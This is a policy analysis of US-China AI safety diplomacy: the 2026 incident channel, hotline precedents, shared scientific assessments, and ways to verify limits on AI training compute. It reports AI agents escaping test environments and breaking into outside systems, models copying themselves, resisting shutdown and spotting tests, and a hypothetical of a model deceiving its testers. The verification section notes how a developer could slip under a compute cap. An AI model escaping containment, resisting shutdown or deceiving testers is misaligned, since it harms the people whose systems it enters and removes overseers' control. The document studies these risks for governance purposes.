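On November 16, 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that people should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. American officials had publicly asked China for such a commitment that spring. The statement included no way to verify compliance, but both governments published it.

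The AI talks then lapsed. Biden left office in January 2025, and the two governments spent much of that year in a trade war. In Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi discussed an official AI dialogue but did not formalise it, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026).

On September 20, eight days after Amodei's essay on slowing AI, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng, who oversees China's economic policy, in Manhattan. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that Bessent suggested each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. Jamieson Greer, the American trade representative, said the talks had excluded chip export controls. China's trade negotiator, Li Chenggang, called the meeting "not bad". The official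 Chinese account, reproduced in Zhang (2026), *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, described the exchanges as candid and constructive. Stanciuc notes that Beijing did not respond to the American proposal that day.

It accepted within the week. Xi visited Washington from September 23 to 25, and both governments then announced a dialogue and an incident channel.

### The two texts compared

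The American version is in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes its passage on AI. The Chinese version is the seventh item in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

| | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
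|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

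The texts are so similar that officials must have agreed on most of the wording together. The main difference is the name of the technology. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said the two leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence". The Chinese text says "AI" throughout. This ambiguity could make it harder for an official to decide quickly whether a misbehaving program is an "SI incident".

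More importantly, neither text obliges a government to report anything, defines an incident or sets a time limit. The same Chinese document says that the two militaries will conclude a separate memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", so an AI accident that looked like a military attack might fall under either arrangement.

### What has happened since

Bessent said in a speech on November 10 that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that China's public summary did not list this exchange. It also found nothing public about who would staff the channel, which incidents would qualify or what should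 follow an alert. Neither government appears to have published these details since, and there is no public report of anyone using the channel.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, for about an hour. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), the Chinese account, reports that Xi called for coordination on AI's security risks and for human control, a theme of his earlier proposals. It does not mention the channel. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC both leaders wanted "at least minimum guardrails" but had not defined them. It is unclear whether officials also met separately for the promised November exchange.

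The next day Bessent described a more definite result. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that, by his account, the leaders had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not take major military actions on its own. This covers far more than the Lima statement on nuclear weapons, but the evidence for it is weaker because the Chinese account of the meeting leaves it out. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. Somebody will also have to decide what counts as a "major" action, since some warships already carry guns that can fire at incoming missiles without human approval.

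### What each side fears

Yuyuantantian's August commentary showed that Beijing fears safety talks could become another way to contain China. Bessent, who leads the talks for Washington, has given it some reason for that fear. In June he said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead, as Seth (2026) reports in *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*. In September, less than two weeks before he met He Lifeng, he said that if China pulled away on AI "then nothing else would matter", according to *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026). George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group told Lim and Kok that China regards this zero-sum thinking as the main problem.

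A channel could also be used against the country that reports honestly. If Beijing disclosed that a Chinese laboratory had lost control of a model, American officials could cite the accident as a reason for tighter chip controls. Chinese officials would consider that risk when deciding whether to report an accident.

Americans worry about leaks because a useful alert would describe what a model did and which software flaws it exploited, and a hostile government could use both. According to Lim and Kok, when American agencies complained of Chinese distillation in September, they added that the Chinese government probably knew about it. Americans also worry that Beijing could draw out the talks while its companies catch up, or offer safety promises in exchange for chips.

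Trump mainly wants to avoid slowing American companies. The Straits Times reports that when he agreed to the alert system in September, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. In Shenzhen, on the same day that he spoke of minimum guardrails, he said he would not allow strong regulation of AI. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that he also opposed global rules. If regulation helps China, as this reasoning implies, an incident channel is about the most Washington can offer, because it operates after something has gone wrong and does not slow companies beforehand.

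Bessent has also criticized American companies, however. After the New York meeting, he blamed OpenAI's management for its agents' attack on Hugging Face and said laboratories could slow down whenever they liked, according to now Finance's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*. He wanted the two governments to agree on procedures for handling runaway agents and hackers who work for no state. Chinese officials could share both concerns without accepting anything else he says about the race. Beijing described the dialogue warmly but did not focus mainly on danger, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

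### How a hotline reassures, and how it fails

A hotline is a confidence-building measure, a modest step that lowers the risk of misreading without limiting either side's forces or technology. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Washington took nearly twelve hours to receive and decode a long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The two governments agreed to set up a direct link the following June. It carried typed text instead of speech, partly to give leaders time to translate and think.

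During the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, and President Lyndon Johnson used the link to tell Moscow that American aircraft were flying towards the ship to help it. Soviet ships were following the American fleet, and without that message their officers might have mistaken the purpose of the flights. Operators tested the line every hour by sending passages of literature, so each side knew the other was listening.

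The 1963 agreement did not require the United States or the Soviet Union to send a message. In 1971 they added a duty to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk a war. This duty is probably the closest model for an AI alert, but it was easier to define because officers know when a warhead is missing. An AI agent can sit unnoticed in a network for weeks.

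Before the Incidents at Sea agreement of May 1972, Soviet and American warships had been harassing each other and sometimes colliding. The agreement banned mock attacks, such as aiming guns at a passing ship, and set out signals for ships operating close together. It did not limit how many ships either navy had or where they sailed. Naval officers from both countries met every year to review what had gone wrong, even when relations were bad in the early 1980s. They had reason to be honest because their own crews were at risk. In AI, the equivalent would be a yearly private meeting of the engineers who investigate accidents. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) similarly argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an emergency.

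American officials have often failed to reach Chinese ones in a crisis. Lim and Kok write that American officials could not get through in 1999, after American planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. In April 2001 an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near the island of Hainan, and for hours Chinese officials did not answer the American ambassador's calls. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary. The Chinese government later said that the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

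In 2001, it seems nobody in Beijing wanted to speak before the leadership had settled on a position, and in 2023 refusing the call was a protest. Better equipment would not have solved either problem. The people on duty need permission to confirm a message and pass on basic facts without waiting for their leaders, and both governments need to agree beforehand that answering concedes nothing.

Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that named contacts, agreed classes of incident and emergency procedures would help clarify what had happened and what each side intended. He thinks a channel can work without deep trust because both countries are vulnerable. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance in Singapore, agrees that the channel is easily achievable but doubts that governments will use it well. He also points out that it excludes companies, a serious gap because a company will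 usually be the first to know about an incident.

### One day after a break-in

Suppose an American company is testing a group of AI agents. At 8 a.m. Beijing time, the agents escape the test environment and break into the computers that run a Chinese container port. By 11 a.m. the company has noticed and is trying to shut them down. By 1 p.m. the cranes have stopped, and the port's engineers can see that the intruder is using American servers.

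Beijing will probably learn of a serious AI incident before Washington does, because Chinese rules in force since November 2025 give network operators only a few hours to report one. Washington may have to wait for the company to tell it. In June 2026 an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, from the magazine Information Age, reports that the Australian government did not hear of the intrusion until September. EconoTimes adds that OpenAI found no evidence of access to individual patients' records. Because Australia is an American ally, nobody there had reason to mistake the intrusion for the start of a war.

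Suppose this time the company calls Washington by noon. American officials can wait until they understand what happened, or they can send a short warning at once. In a good first message, they would explain that an American company's AI agents have entered systems in China, that no government agency sent them, and that the company is shutting them down. They would also list the internet addresses the agents are using and promise another message in four hours. They would not have to describe the model or the software flaws, so they would reveal very little sensitive information.

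Chinese officials will disconnect the port whatever the message says. It will be harder for them to decide whether to call the break-in an attack, and perhaps retaliate. American spies do break into Chinese networks, and a spy agency caught doing so might also claim it was an accident. According to EconoTimes's summary of his article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Christopher LaRoche warns that without shared criteria a technical failure could look like an attack.

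The timing of the message can help Beijing tell an accident from a deliberate operation. Suppose Chinese analysts initially put the chance of an accident at 40%. Of 1,000 such break-ins, they would then expect 400 to be accidents and 600 to be deliberate. The table uses invented figures for how an American government might behave in each case.

| What Beijing hears within the day | Accidents | Deliberate operations | Chance of an accident (40% before) |
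|---|---|---|---|
| A warning before Beijing complains | 280 | 30 | 90% |
| An explanation only after Beijing complains | 80 | 210 | 28% |
| Nothing | 40 | 360 | 10% |

An early warning is convincing because a government would rarely reveal its own secret operation before the target had found it. If Washington gives the same explanation a few hours later, in answer to a complaint, it looks worse than before it spoke. But the delay is suspicious only if the American government usually learns of accidents in time. If companies take weeks to tell it, an honest government will often be late too, and Beijing can conclude less from the delay. The most useful improvement to the channel may therefore be a domestic rule requiring companies to alert their own government within a few hours.

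In the reverse case, an American bank finds an intruder built on a Chinese open-source model. Bessent has described the channel as a way for a government to give notice of a serious incident involving its models, but anyone can download this one, and Chinese officials may not know who is running it. "We do not know yet" would be honest but would sound evasive in Washington. The two governments could agree now to accept it as a first reply, provided a fuller one follows by a set hour, and to avoid blaming each other in public until then.

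### Should AI be kept apart from trade?

The same officials run the AI talks and the trade talks. Bessent and He discussed both in New York, and the September announcements covered AI along with tariffs, farm goods and coal. Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the leaders also extended their trade truce by two months, to January 10, 2027. Greer tried to separate safety from the trade issue closest to it by excluding chips.

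The main reason for keeping them apart is that an alarm has to work when relations are at their worst. In August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, China cancelled talks on military safety at sea and suspended talks on climate change. Either government could suspend an AI channel in the same way if it treated the channel as a favour to the other. Governments can avoid this, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with the Incidents at Sea agreement. In 1972, two weeks before a summit in Moscow, Nixon announced the mining of North Vietnam's harbours, where Soviet ships were unloading. The Soviet leaders were angry, but they held the summit and signed the agreement because they wanted it for their own reasons.

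One argument for linking the AI talks to trade is that China has consistently asked to reopen the chip controls, and talks that exclude them can look as if Washington chose the topics. Trade also gives both governments a reason to keep meeting. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports Chen's suggestion that farm trade is a relatively easy place to start and could build trust. A Treasury secretary and a vice premier can also get decisions from their leaders more easily than the officials who met in Geneva could.

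The channel has survived so far, even though the Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to rented chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Xi still called for more coordination on AI. This is mildly encouraging, though agreeing to talk is easier than reporting an embarrassing accident during a dispute. If the truce expires in January without a replacement, that will test whether officials still respond to each other through the channel.

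It is probably best to keep the alert channel out of all bargaining but allow exchanges over larger commitments, such as outside testing of models before release. Beijing might reasonably expect something in return for such commitments. Easier chip licences would at least be relevant, because chips are less dangerous to sell when the models they run are better tested. If a safety promise were traded for soybean purchases, outsiders could learn how much China wanted the promise or how much America wanted to sell soybeans, but nothing about either country's models.

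### The four questions

Unlike the chip rules, the channel applies equally to both countries, which meets part of Yuyuantantian's demand for equal treatment. But it commits them to very little, since either can stay silent about an incident without breaking a promise. Washington and Beijing could each promise to require prompt reports from their own companies and to tell the other about any incident that reaches its country. Washington would then have to impose a new reporting duty on American laboratories, which Trump's remarks in Shenzhen make doubtful.

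The US and Chinese governments give up almost nothing by setting up a channel, so agreeing to one shows little about whether they take AI risk seriously. Reporting an AI accident through it would show more, because the admission would be humiliating. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet government told the world nothing for two days, until Swedish instruments had detected the radiation. The most persuasive alert would be about an accident that the other government could not have discovered by itself.

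Each side can hold regular tests to check whether the other answers, as the operators of the 1963 link did, and can compare an alert with its own network records. But neither can see an accident that stays inside a foreign laboratory. A yearly review would help a little, because American and Chinese officials would each have to explain why an incident that a company in their country later made public had never come through the channel.

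The channel imposes no restrictions that could be eased. Washington might count a good record of alerts towards a safety condition for chip licences, but it would be a mistake to judge that record by how few accidents China reported, because Chinese officials could improve it by not reporting accidents.

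## Shared scientific assessments and unofficial dialogues

A government can report a single accident through an incident channel. It is harder to persuade a rival that advanced AI is dangerous in general, because the rival will ask who did the research and who paid for it. Since 2023, scientists from many countries have tried to address that suspicion by assessing the danger together, so that no single government controls the findings.

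### Bletchley and the quarrel over inviting China

Britain held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak invited China, and his predecessor, Liz Truss, urged him to withdraw the invitation because Beijing saw AI as a means of state control. Sunak replied that any serious AI strategy had to at least try to include all the leading AI powers. A Chinese vice minister of science attended the first day, but Sunak limited the second to a smaller group of friendly governments and companies, who discussed testing new models.

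The United States, China and 27 others signed the Bletchley summit's declaration. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) quotes its warning about "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Signing required no sacrifice, but the declaration made it harder for Chinese officials to call loss of control a purely American idea, or for American officials to say that Beijing had never acknowledged it.

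China's participation in later meetings has varied. In Seoul in May 2024, it joined the ministers' discussions but did not sign their statement. The United States, Britain and several partners also agreed there to form a network of national AI safety institutes, which did not include China. Wasil and Durgin noted that China had not announced an institute of its own. At the Paris summit in February 2025, as Chinese experts were launching their safety association, China signed the closing statement, which said little about catastrophic risk. The United States and Britain refused to sign. Common Dreams reported that before the next summit closed, in New Delhi in February 2026, India's technology minister hoped more than 80 countries would endorse its declaration.

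Exclusion from the network is probably more serious, because its members work out how to test models. If Chinese testers don't take part, they have less reason to trust the results.

### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at Bletchley also asked for a regular review of the science. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, chairs it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) drew on more than 100 experts for the second edition, published that February. Over 30 countries and international organisations nominated an advisory panel, whose members could comment on drafts but not veto anything. Some nominees are close to their governments, such as Canada's chief science adviser, who is listed in *International AI Safety Report*, a British government notice from 2025. Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, the Montreal institute that Bengio founded, provide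 the writers' support staff.

China nominated an adviser for the 2026 edition, but the United States did not. Bengio said the US government had commented on earlier drafts and then declined to back the final one. Two Tsinghua scientists, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, were among the senior advisers. The companies that reviewed the draft included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. None were from mainland China. A Chinese sceptic could fairly object that the American developers had a chance to comment on how the review described their technology, while their Chinese competitors did not.

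Bengio and colleagues wrote that current systems lacked the abilities needed to permanently escape human control, but were improving in relevant ways, such as working without supervision. Models had also become more likely to tell a test from real use, so testers might miss dangerous abilities. Their restraint about extreme risk makes the review more credible, since writers who only wanted to frighten people would not have said that current models were too weak to escape control. The review covered evidence published before December 2025, seven months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

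### The United Nations panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) passed without a vote, so neither Washington nor Beijing formally opposed it. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, more than 2,600 people applied for the 40 seats. The secretary-general chose a list of candidates, with no more than two of any nationality, and the General Assembly appointed them for three years. The panel may study only non-military AI, and the UN does not review its findings.

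By the time the General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, the American government had turned against the panel. The United States demanded a recorded vote and lost 117 to 2, with only Paraguay on its side. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, the American delegate called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The *Inquirer*, a Philippine newspaper, reports that the United States refused to cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. China voted in favour, and its delegate asked the panel to make capacity-building (help for countries with less AI) a "core issue".

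These votes are weak evidence of how seriously either government takes extreme risk. The American delegate objected to the UN's role but did not deny the danger. China supported a panel that has no power to regulate, and asked it to focus on the subject that already dominates Chinese diplomacy.

Two of the panel's members are Chinese and two are American. All members serve in a personal capacity, but many have employers with an interest in the results. Four work mainly for large American technology companies, according to Oweke's *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Ukraine abstained partly because of the Russian member, Andrei Neznamov, whom the United Nations' *Panel Members* lists as a managing director at Sberbank, a state-owned bank. The governments of Germany, Japan and Spain supported the panel's work with money or services, as did the Omidyar Network Fund, a private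 foundation. The American and Chinese governments are not on the list of donors.

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), published in July after only three months' work, warns that the gap between what AI can do and how well people manage it "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". The report, which makes no policy recommendations, finds that developers lack reliable ways to keep control of highly autonomous systems, and that models in laboratory tests have broken safety instructions in order to avoid being shut down.

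Bengio also co-chairs this panel, with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. Two other members, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, were senior advisers to Bengio's earlier review. A government should therefore not count the two assessments as wholly separate evidence, because a mistake by Bengio and his colleagues could appear in both.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The International Dialogues on AI Safety, or IDAIS, are private meetings of senior Chinese and Western scientists. The organisers, not governments, choose the participants. FAR.AI, a research non-profit in California, helped to start the series. IDAIS lists four meetings: Oxford in 2023, Beijing and Venice in 2024, and Shanghai in July 2025. Yao and Bengio signed the first three statements, according to *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Turing Award with Bengio, signed the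 statements from Beijing and Venice.

These scientists have gone further than either official assessment. In 2024 they warned that unsafe AI might pose "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes". At their Oxford meeting they asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety. In Beijing they proposed red lines, which Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* summarises as a ban on developing AI that can copy or improve itself, seek power or deceive its creators. In Venice they added that developers should have to show their own governments that their systems will not cross such lines, and that countries could refuse market access to those that did not comply. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) also calls for emergency planning and independent research on verification.

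The statements confirm that some of China's most respected computer scientists share the fear, but they are poor evidence of how common that fear is. The organisers mostly invited people who were already worried, and scientists who think the danger is exaggerated had no reason to come.

### Track 1.5 and Track 2 dialogue

Diplomats call unofficial talks Track 2 if only outside experts take part, and Track 1.5 if officials join in a private capacity. Participants can try out ideas that their governments would not yet propose, and the governments can disown any that fail.

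Such talks have occasionally produced evidence as well as ideas. In 1986 American seismologists set up instruments near the main Soviet nuclear test site under an agreement between the Soviet Academy of Sciences and the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group. The Soviet Union had paused its tests at the time, and the US government doubted that anyone could monitor a ban. The private project showed that the Soviet Union would admit foreign monitors, although the scientists had to switch off their instruments during tests once Soviet testing resumed.

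On AI, the results so far are more modest. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University have held a dialogue on AI and national security since 2019, and its members have compiled a shared glossary. This is useful because the two governments did not use the same name for AI in their September announcements. In Brookings' *From Geneva*, R. David Edelman, a former White House official, draws on seven years of Track 2 talks on this subject. Edelman and the interviewer, Ryan Hass, stress the value of continuing such talks while the two countries compete, and describe shared worries about AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons.

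Participants tend to speak well of dialogues they have spent years on, so their praise is weak evidence that the talks work. Governments have other reasons to discount the talks. An American professor cannot make promises for the US government, and may have served a president whom the current one despises. Chinese participants often have closer ties to their government, which helps their reports reach senior officials but leaves Americans unsure whether they are hearing a scientist's opinion or an approved position. The talks are usually private, so outsiders cannot judge what anyone conceded. Officials may also worry that their experts will reveal too much, as American officials worried when their nuclear weapons scientists visited China.

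The same people often appear in several of these forums. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, for example, helped write Bengio's review and convenes Track 2 dialogues, according to Singer and Munga (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. This overlap helps ideas spread between forums, but outsiders may see any agreement among them as the view of one small group.

### The argument that people construct the risk

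A deeper objection is that nobody can assess AI risk from a neutral position. In *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, Dong (2025), writing at Tsinghua, asks why warnings of extinction have not united humanity, and answers that countries now compete over how to define the danger. Nuclear weapons have a measurable blast and climate change has measurable indicators, but no one can prove whether the greatest risk from AI is unemployment, discrimination or a takeover by superintelligence, so each party can choose the risk that suits it.

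By this account, Americans talk about existential risk from frontier models because this presents Silicon Valley as both the source of the danger and a necessary partner in controlling it. Europeans emphasise ethics and trustworthy AI, where they have experience as regulators. Chinese officials call AI safety a global public good, which lets them challenge Western dominance. Companies also prefer the safety tests they do well on. Dong concludes that "AI risk is constructed", but not that it is unreal. Dong would let different systems of governance compete and learn from each other instead of seeking one global agreement.

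Dong's essay appeared in *China Daily*, a state newspaper, but its argument applies to Beijing as much as to Washington. Some Western critics agree with part of it. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) point out in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the panel's emphasis on catastrophic risk resembles the research interests of its best-known members, and that the panel did not explain how it chose its priorities. They also object that the panel criticises developers for testing their own models but relies heavily on evidence from developers. The panel names its donors but not the amounts they gave, and it has not published its members' interests. Tucker and colleagues do not allege that anyone has captured the panel.

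There is also evidence that priorities follow interests. Organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions before the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first.

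### What shared work can settle

Joint authorship can show that scientists in more than one country share a concern. When Chinese and American scientists sign the same warning, an official in Beijing can no longer dismiss it as an American invention. But joint authors often reach agreement by using vague language. The UN panel reported only a "broad consensus" and said that no member had to endorse every point. Readers would learn more if the panel published its disagreements, particularly any between its Chinese and American members.

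When methods are open, sceptics can repeat the work, and a repeated result is much harder to attribute to the first author's motives. Suppose a Chinese official thinks there is a 30% chance that a certain model deceives its testers. An American company then reports that it does. The official believes the company would report deception in 90% of cases where it was real and, because alarming news attracts attention and money, in 60% of cases where it was not. A Chinese laboratory then checks the finding. The table uses invented figures to show how many of 1,000 such cases would fit what the official has seen.

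| What the official has seen | Cases where the model deceives (300) | Cases where it does not (700) | Chance that it deceives |
|---|---|---|---|
| The American report alone | 270 | 420 | 39% |
| The report, confirmed by the same test rerun in China | 216 | 252 | 46% |
| The report, confirmed by a different test designed in China | 216 | 42 | 84% |

Rerunning the American test helps only a little here, because a flawed test will often produce the same wrong result twice. A second test with different flaws is much more persuasive. This makes Shanghai AI Lab's evaluations valuable, because the lab designed them itself.

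People can disagree about what even good experiments show. In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University reported that two openly released models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, had made working copies of themselves in 50% and 90% of trials respectively. This seemed to cross one of the red lines from the Beijing dialogue. In 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute published a broader set of tests, which included tasks such as obtaining money and computers. It concluded that models could manage many of the steps but were not yet a credible threat. These models are now long out of date, but such results are still difficult to interpret. Both teams described their methods, so readers can see that they disagreed mostly about what should count as replication.

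Dong is therefore right about definitions and priorities, but the argument is weaker when rivals have confirmed a measured result for themselves. Experiments can show that a model resists shutdown in a given test, but not whether that matters more than unemployment, how likely extinction is, or which country should slow down first. Scientists who sign a joint warning have not endorsed chip controls, and an American official who cites them to support those controls will revive the same suspicion their work was meant to reduce.

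The shared assessments also seem to influence policy in both countries. Participants at a closed meeting summarised by Tanner and colleagues said that Chinese AI law now includes the risk categories from Bengio's reviews: misuse, malfunction and systemic risk. California's rules on reporting AI incidents draw partly on the same work. Chinese officials would have little reason to adopt the categories if they thought they were merely an American ploy.

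### The four questions

None of these bodies can bind a government. The UN panel is not even allowed to recommend policies, and no leading developer appears to have accepted the IDAIS scientists' demand that it spend a third of its research budget on safety. As a modest commitment, governments could promise to respond publicly to the panel's main findings within, say, six months, and to explain why they reject any of them.

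Supporting a panel also requires very little of a government, so China's vote for one is weak evidence of concern, as is a government's signature on a summit declaration. Individual scientists risk more, because colleagues at home may doubt their loyalty. Washington and Beijing could make their support more convincing by giving the UN panel unpublished results from their own tests, including embarrassing ones.

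Shared assessments are easier to check than most official measures, because anyone can read the reports and follow their references. But outsiders cannot repeat an experiment on a model that its developer keeps private, or a weapons test that is too dangerous to publish. Examiners from a country that both sides trust, perhaps Singapore, could repeat some of that work and publish the results without the details. The UN panel could remove another cause of doubt by publishing its members' interests.

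The assessments impose no restrictions that could be eased. Their findings could inform a safety condition on chip licences, but it would be unwise to let the UN panel decide whether a Chinese developer had met that condition. If billions of dollars in chip sales depended on the panel's findings, both governments would fight over who sat on it, and its members would lose much of the independence that makes their warnings useful.

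## Proposals to verify limits on AI training

Scientists in rival countries can test each other's findings about AI, but governments have a harder time checking whether a rival is keeping a promise to limit AI development. If the United States and China agreed to such limits, each would worry that the other was secretly breaking them, as the Soviet Union did with a biological weapons treaty that had no inspectors.

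Researchers have closely studied a cap on the computing power a developer may use to train a single model. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips, which inspectors can count. Neither government has proposed such a cap, and those who have proposed one disagree on the level. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight sets of proposals, four of which name limits, from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. The examples below use 10^26, the level at which California's and New York's AI laws begin to apply to a model.

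### How many chips a forbidden run needs

Nvidia's H100, an AI chip that went on sale in 2022, can do about 10^15 operations a second. In practice developers get perhaps 40% of that, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. At that rate, one chip does about 3 × 10^21 operations in 90 days (7.8 million seconds), so a training run of 10^26 operations needs roughly 32,000 chips to finish in that time. A developer trying to evade a limit could do the same run with about 8,000 chips over a year.

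Better algorithms make limits on AI training harder to verify every year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. The table applies this rate to a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today, using Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of about 10 megawatts of electricity for 10,000 H100s.

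| When the run takes place | Chips needed for 90 days | Electricity | What the site might look like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 32,000 | 32 MW | A large data centre with cooling towers |
| After one year | 5,400 | 5.4 MW | A smaller data centre, hard to identify from above |
| After two years | 900 | 0.9 MW | A building with the cooling equipment of a supermarket |
| After three years | 150 | 0.15 MW | One or two shipping containers |

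Newer chips can do more than twice as much computation as an H100, which further reduces the number of chips needed. A cap would have to fall by a factor of about six each year just to keep forbidding the same models.

A cap of 10^26 operations per training run may already be too high. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year took fewer operations than that to train, including some that advanced the frontier. The cap would have allowed all of those. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the essay, Kaplan thinks a developer could possibly stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 operations in a single run, even if it did nothing to slow down.

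Since June, Anthropic has recommended a lower legal threshold of 10^25 operations. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish thinks this would affect the company more than most developers, because it trains its models more efficiently. But a training run of that size needs only about 3,200 chips and 3 megawatts. Some of the best models in the world can now be trained under a cap that outsiders can check from a distance, and a cap low enough to stop them is very hard to check without going inside data centers.

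In a forum post the next day, *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) called the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on checking computing power. Vladimir Nesov replied that the strongest models could still have used more than 10^26, since the disclosure covered only "most" models. If the worst dangers appear only in the strongest models, the cap would still be useful for a while. Kaplan also calls computing power perhaps the most important resource in AI research, since developers use a great deal of it on experiments that a limit on single runs would not cover.

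Limits could also be based on other measures. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested basing them partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its developer trains it further by trial and error. Kaplan objects that this later training can matter more. By OpenAI's figures, GPT-4.5 had a better loss than o3, yet o3 scored 149 on Anthropic's combined scale of abilities and GPT-4.5 only 137, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose limiting all the computing power a company spends on making AI more capable, including experiments. Such a limit would be more closely tied to AI progress, but inspectors would have to learn what each computing job was for.

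Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* proposes that the United States and China limit how many gigawatts of new data centres they build. This would be by far the easiest limit to check, because the sites are visible from space. However, it would not prevent the training of any particular model. One gigawatt runs about a million H100s, which could finish a training run of 10^26 operations in three days.

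Any such agreement would probably have to be temporary. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two rivals. As computing power grows during the pause, a secret project could reach the frozen frontier sooner, leaving the other side less time to respond. In one example, cooperation can last 18.9 months. Safety research that both countries carry out and verify extends this to 25.5 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, but they suggest that cheaper monitoring would let a pause last longer.

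### Six ways to check

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) divides verification into finding the chips, ruling out sites too small for a large training run, and showing that the remaining sites are not conducting one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes several largely independent sets of checks, so that one can catch what another misses. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report by Ben Harack and colleagues at Oxford, covers much of the same material. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the measures it covers include inspectors, cameras, devices on and beside chips, a register of chip locations and protection for whistleblowers.

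| Method | What it can detect | What it reveals to the rival | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips from factory to data centre | Chips that go missing | Who owns how many chips, and where | Mostly familiar methods, but needs a shared register |
| Satellite images and power records | Large undeclared data centres | Little from images; more about local industry from power records | Usable now, unreliable below about 10 MW |
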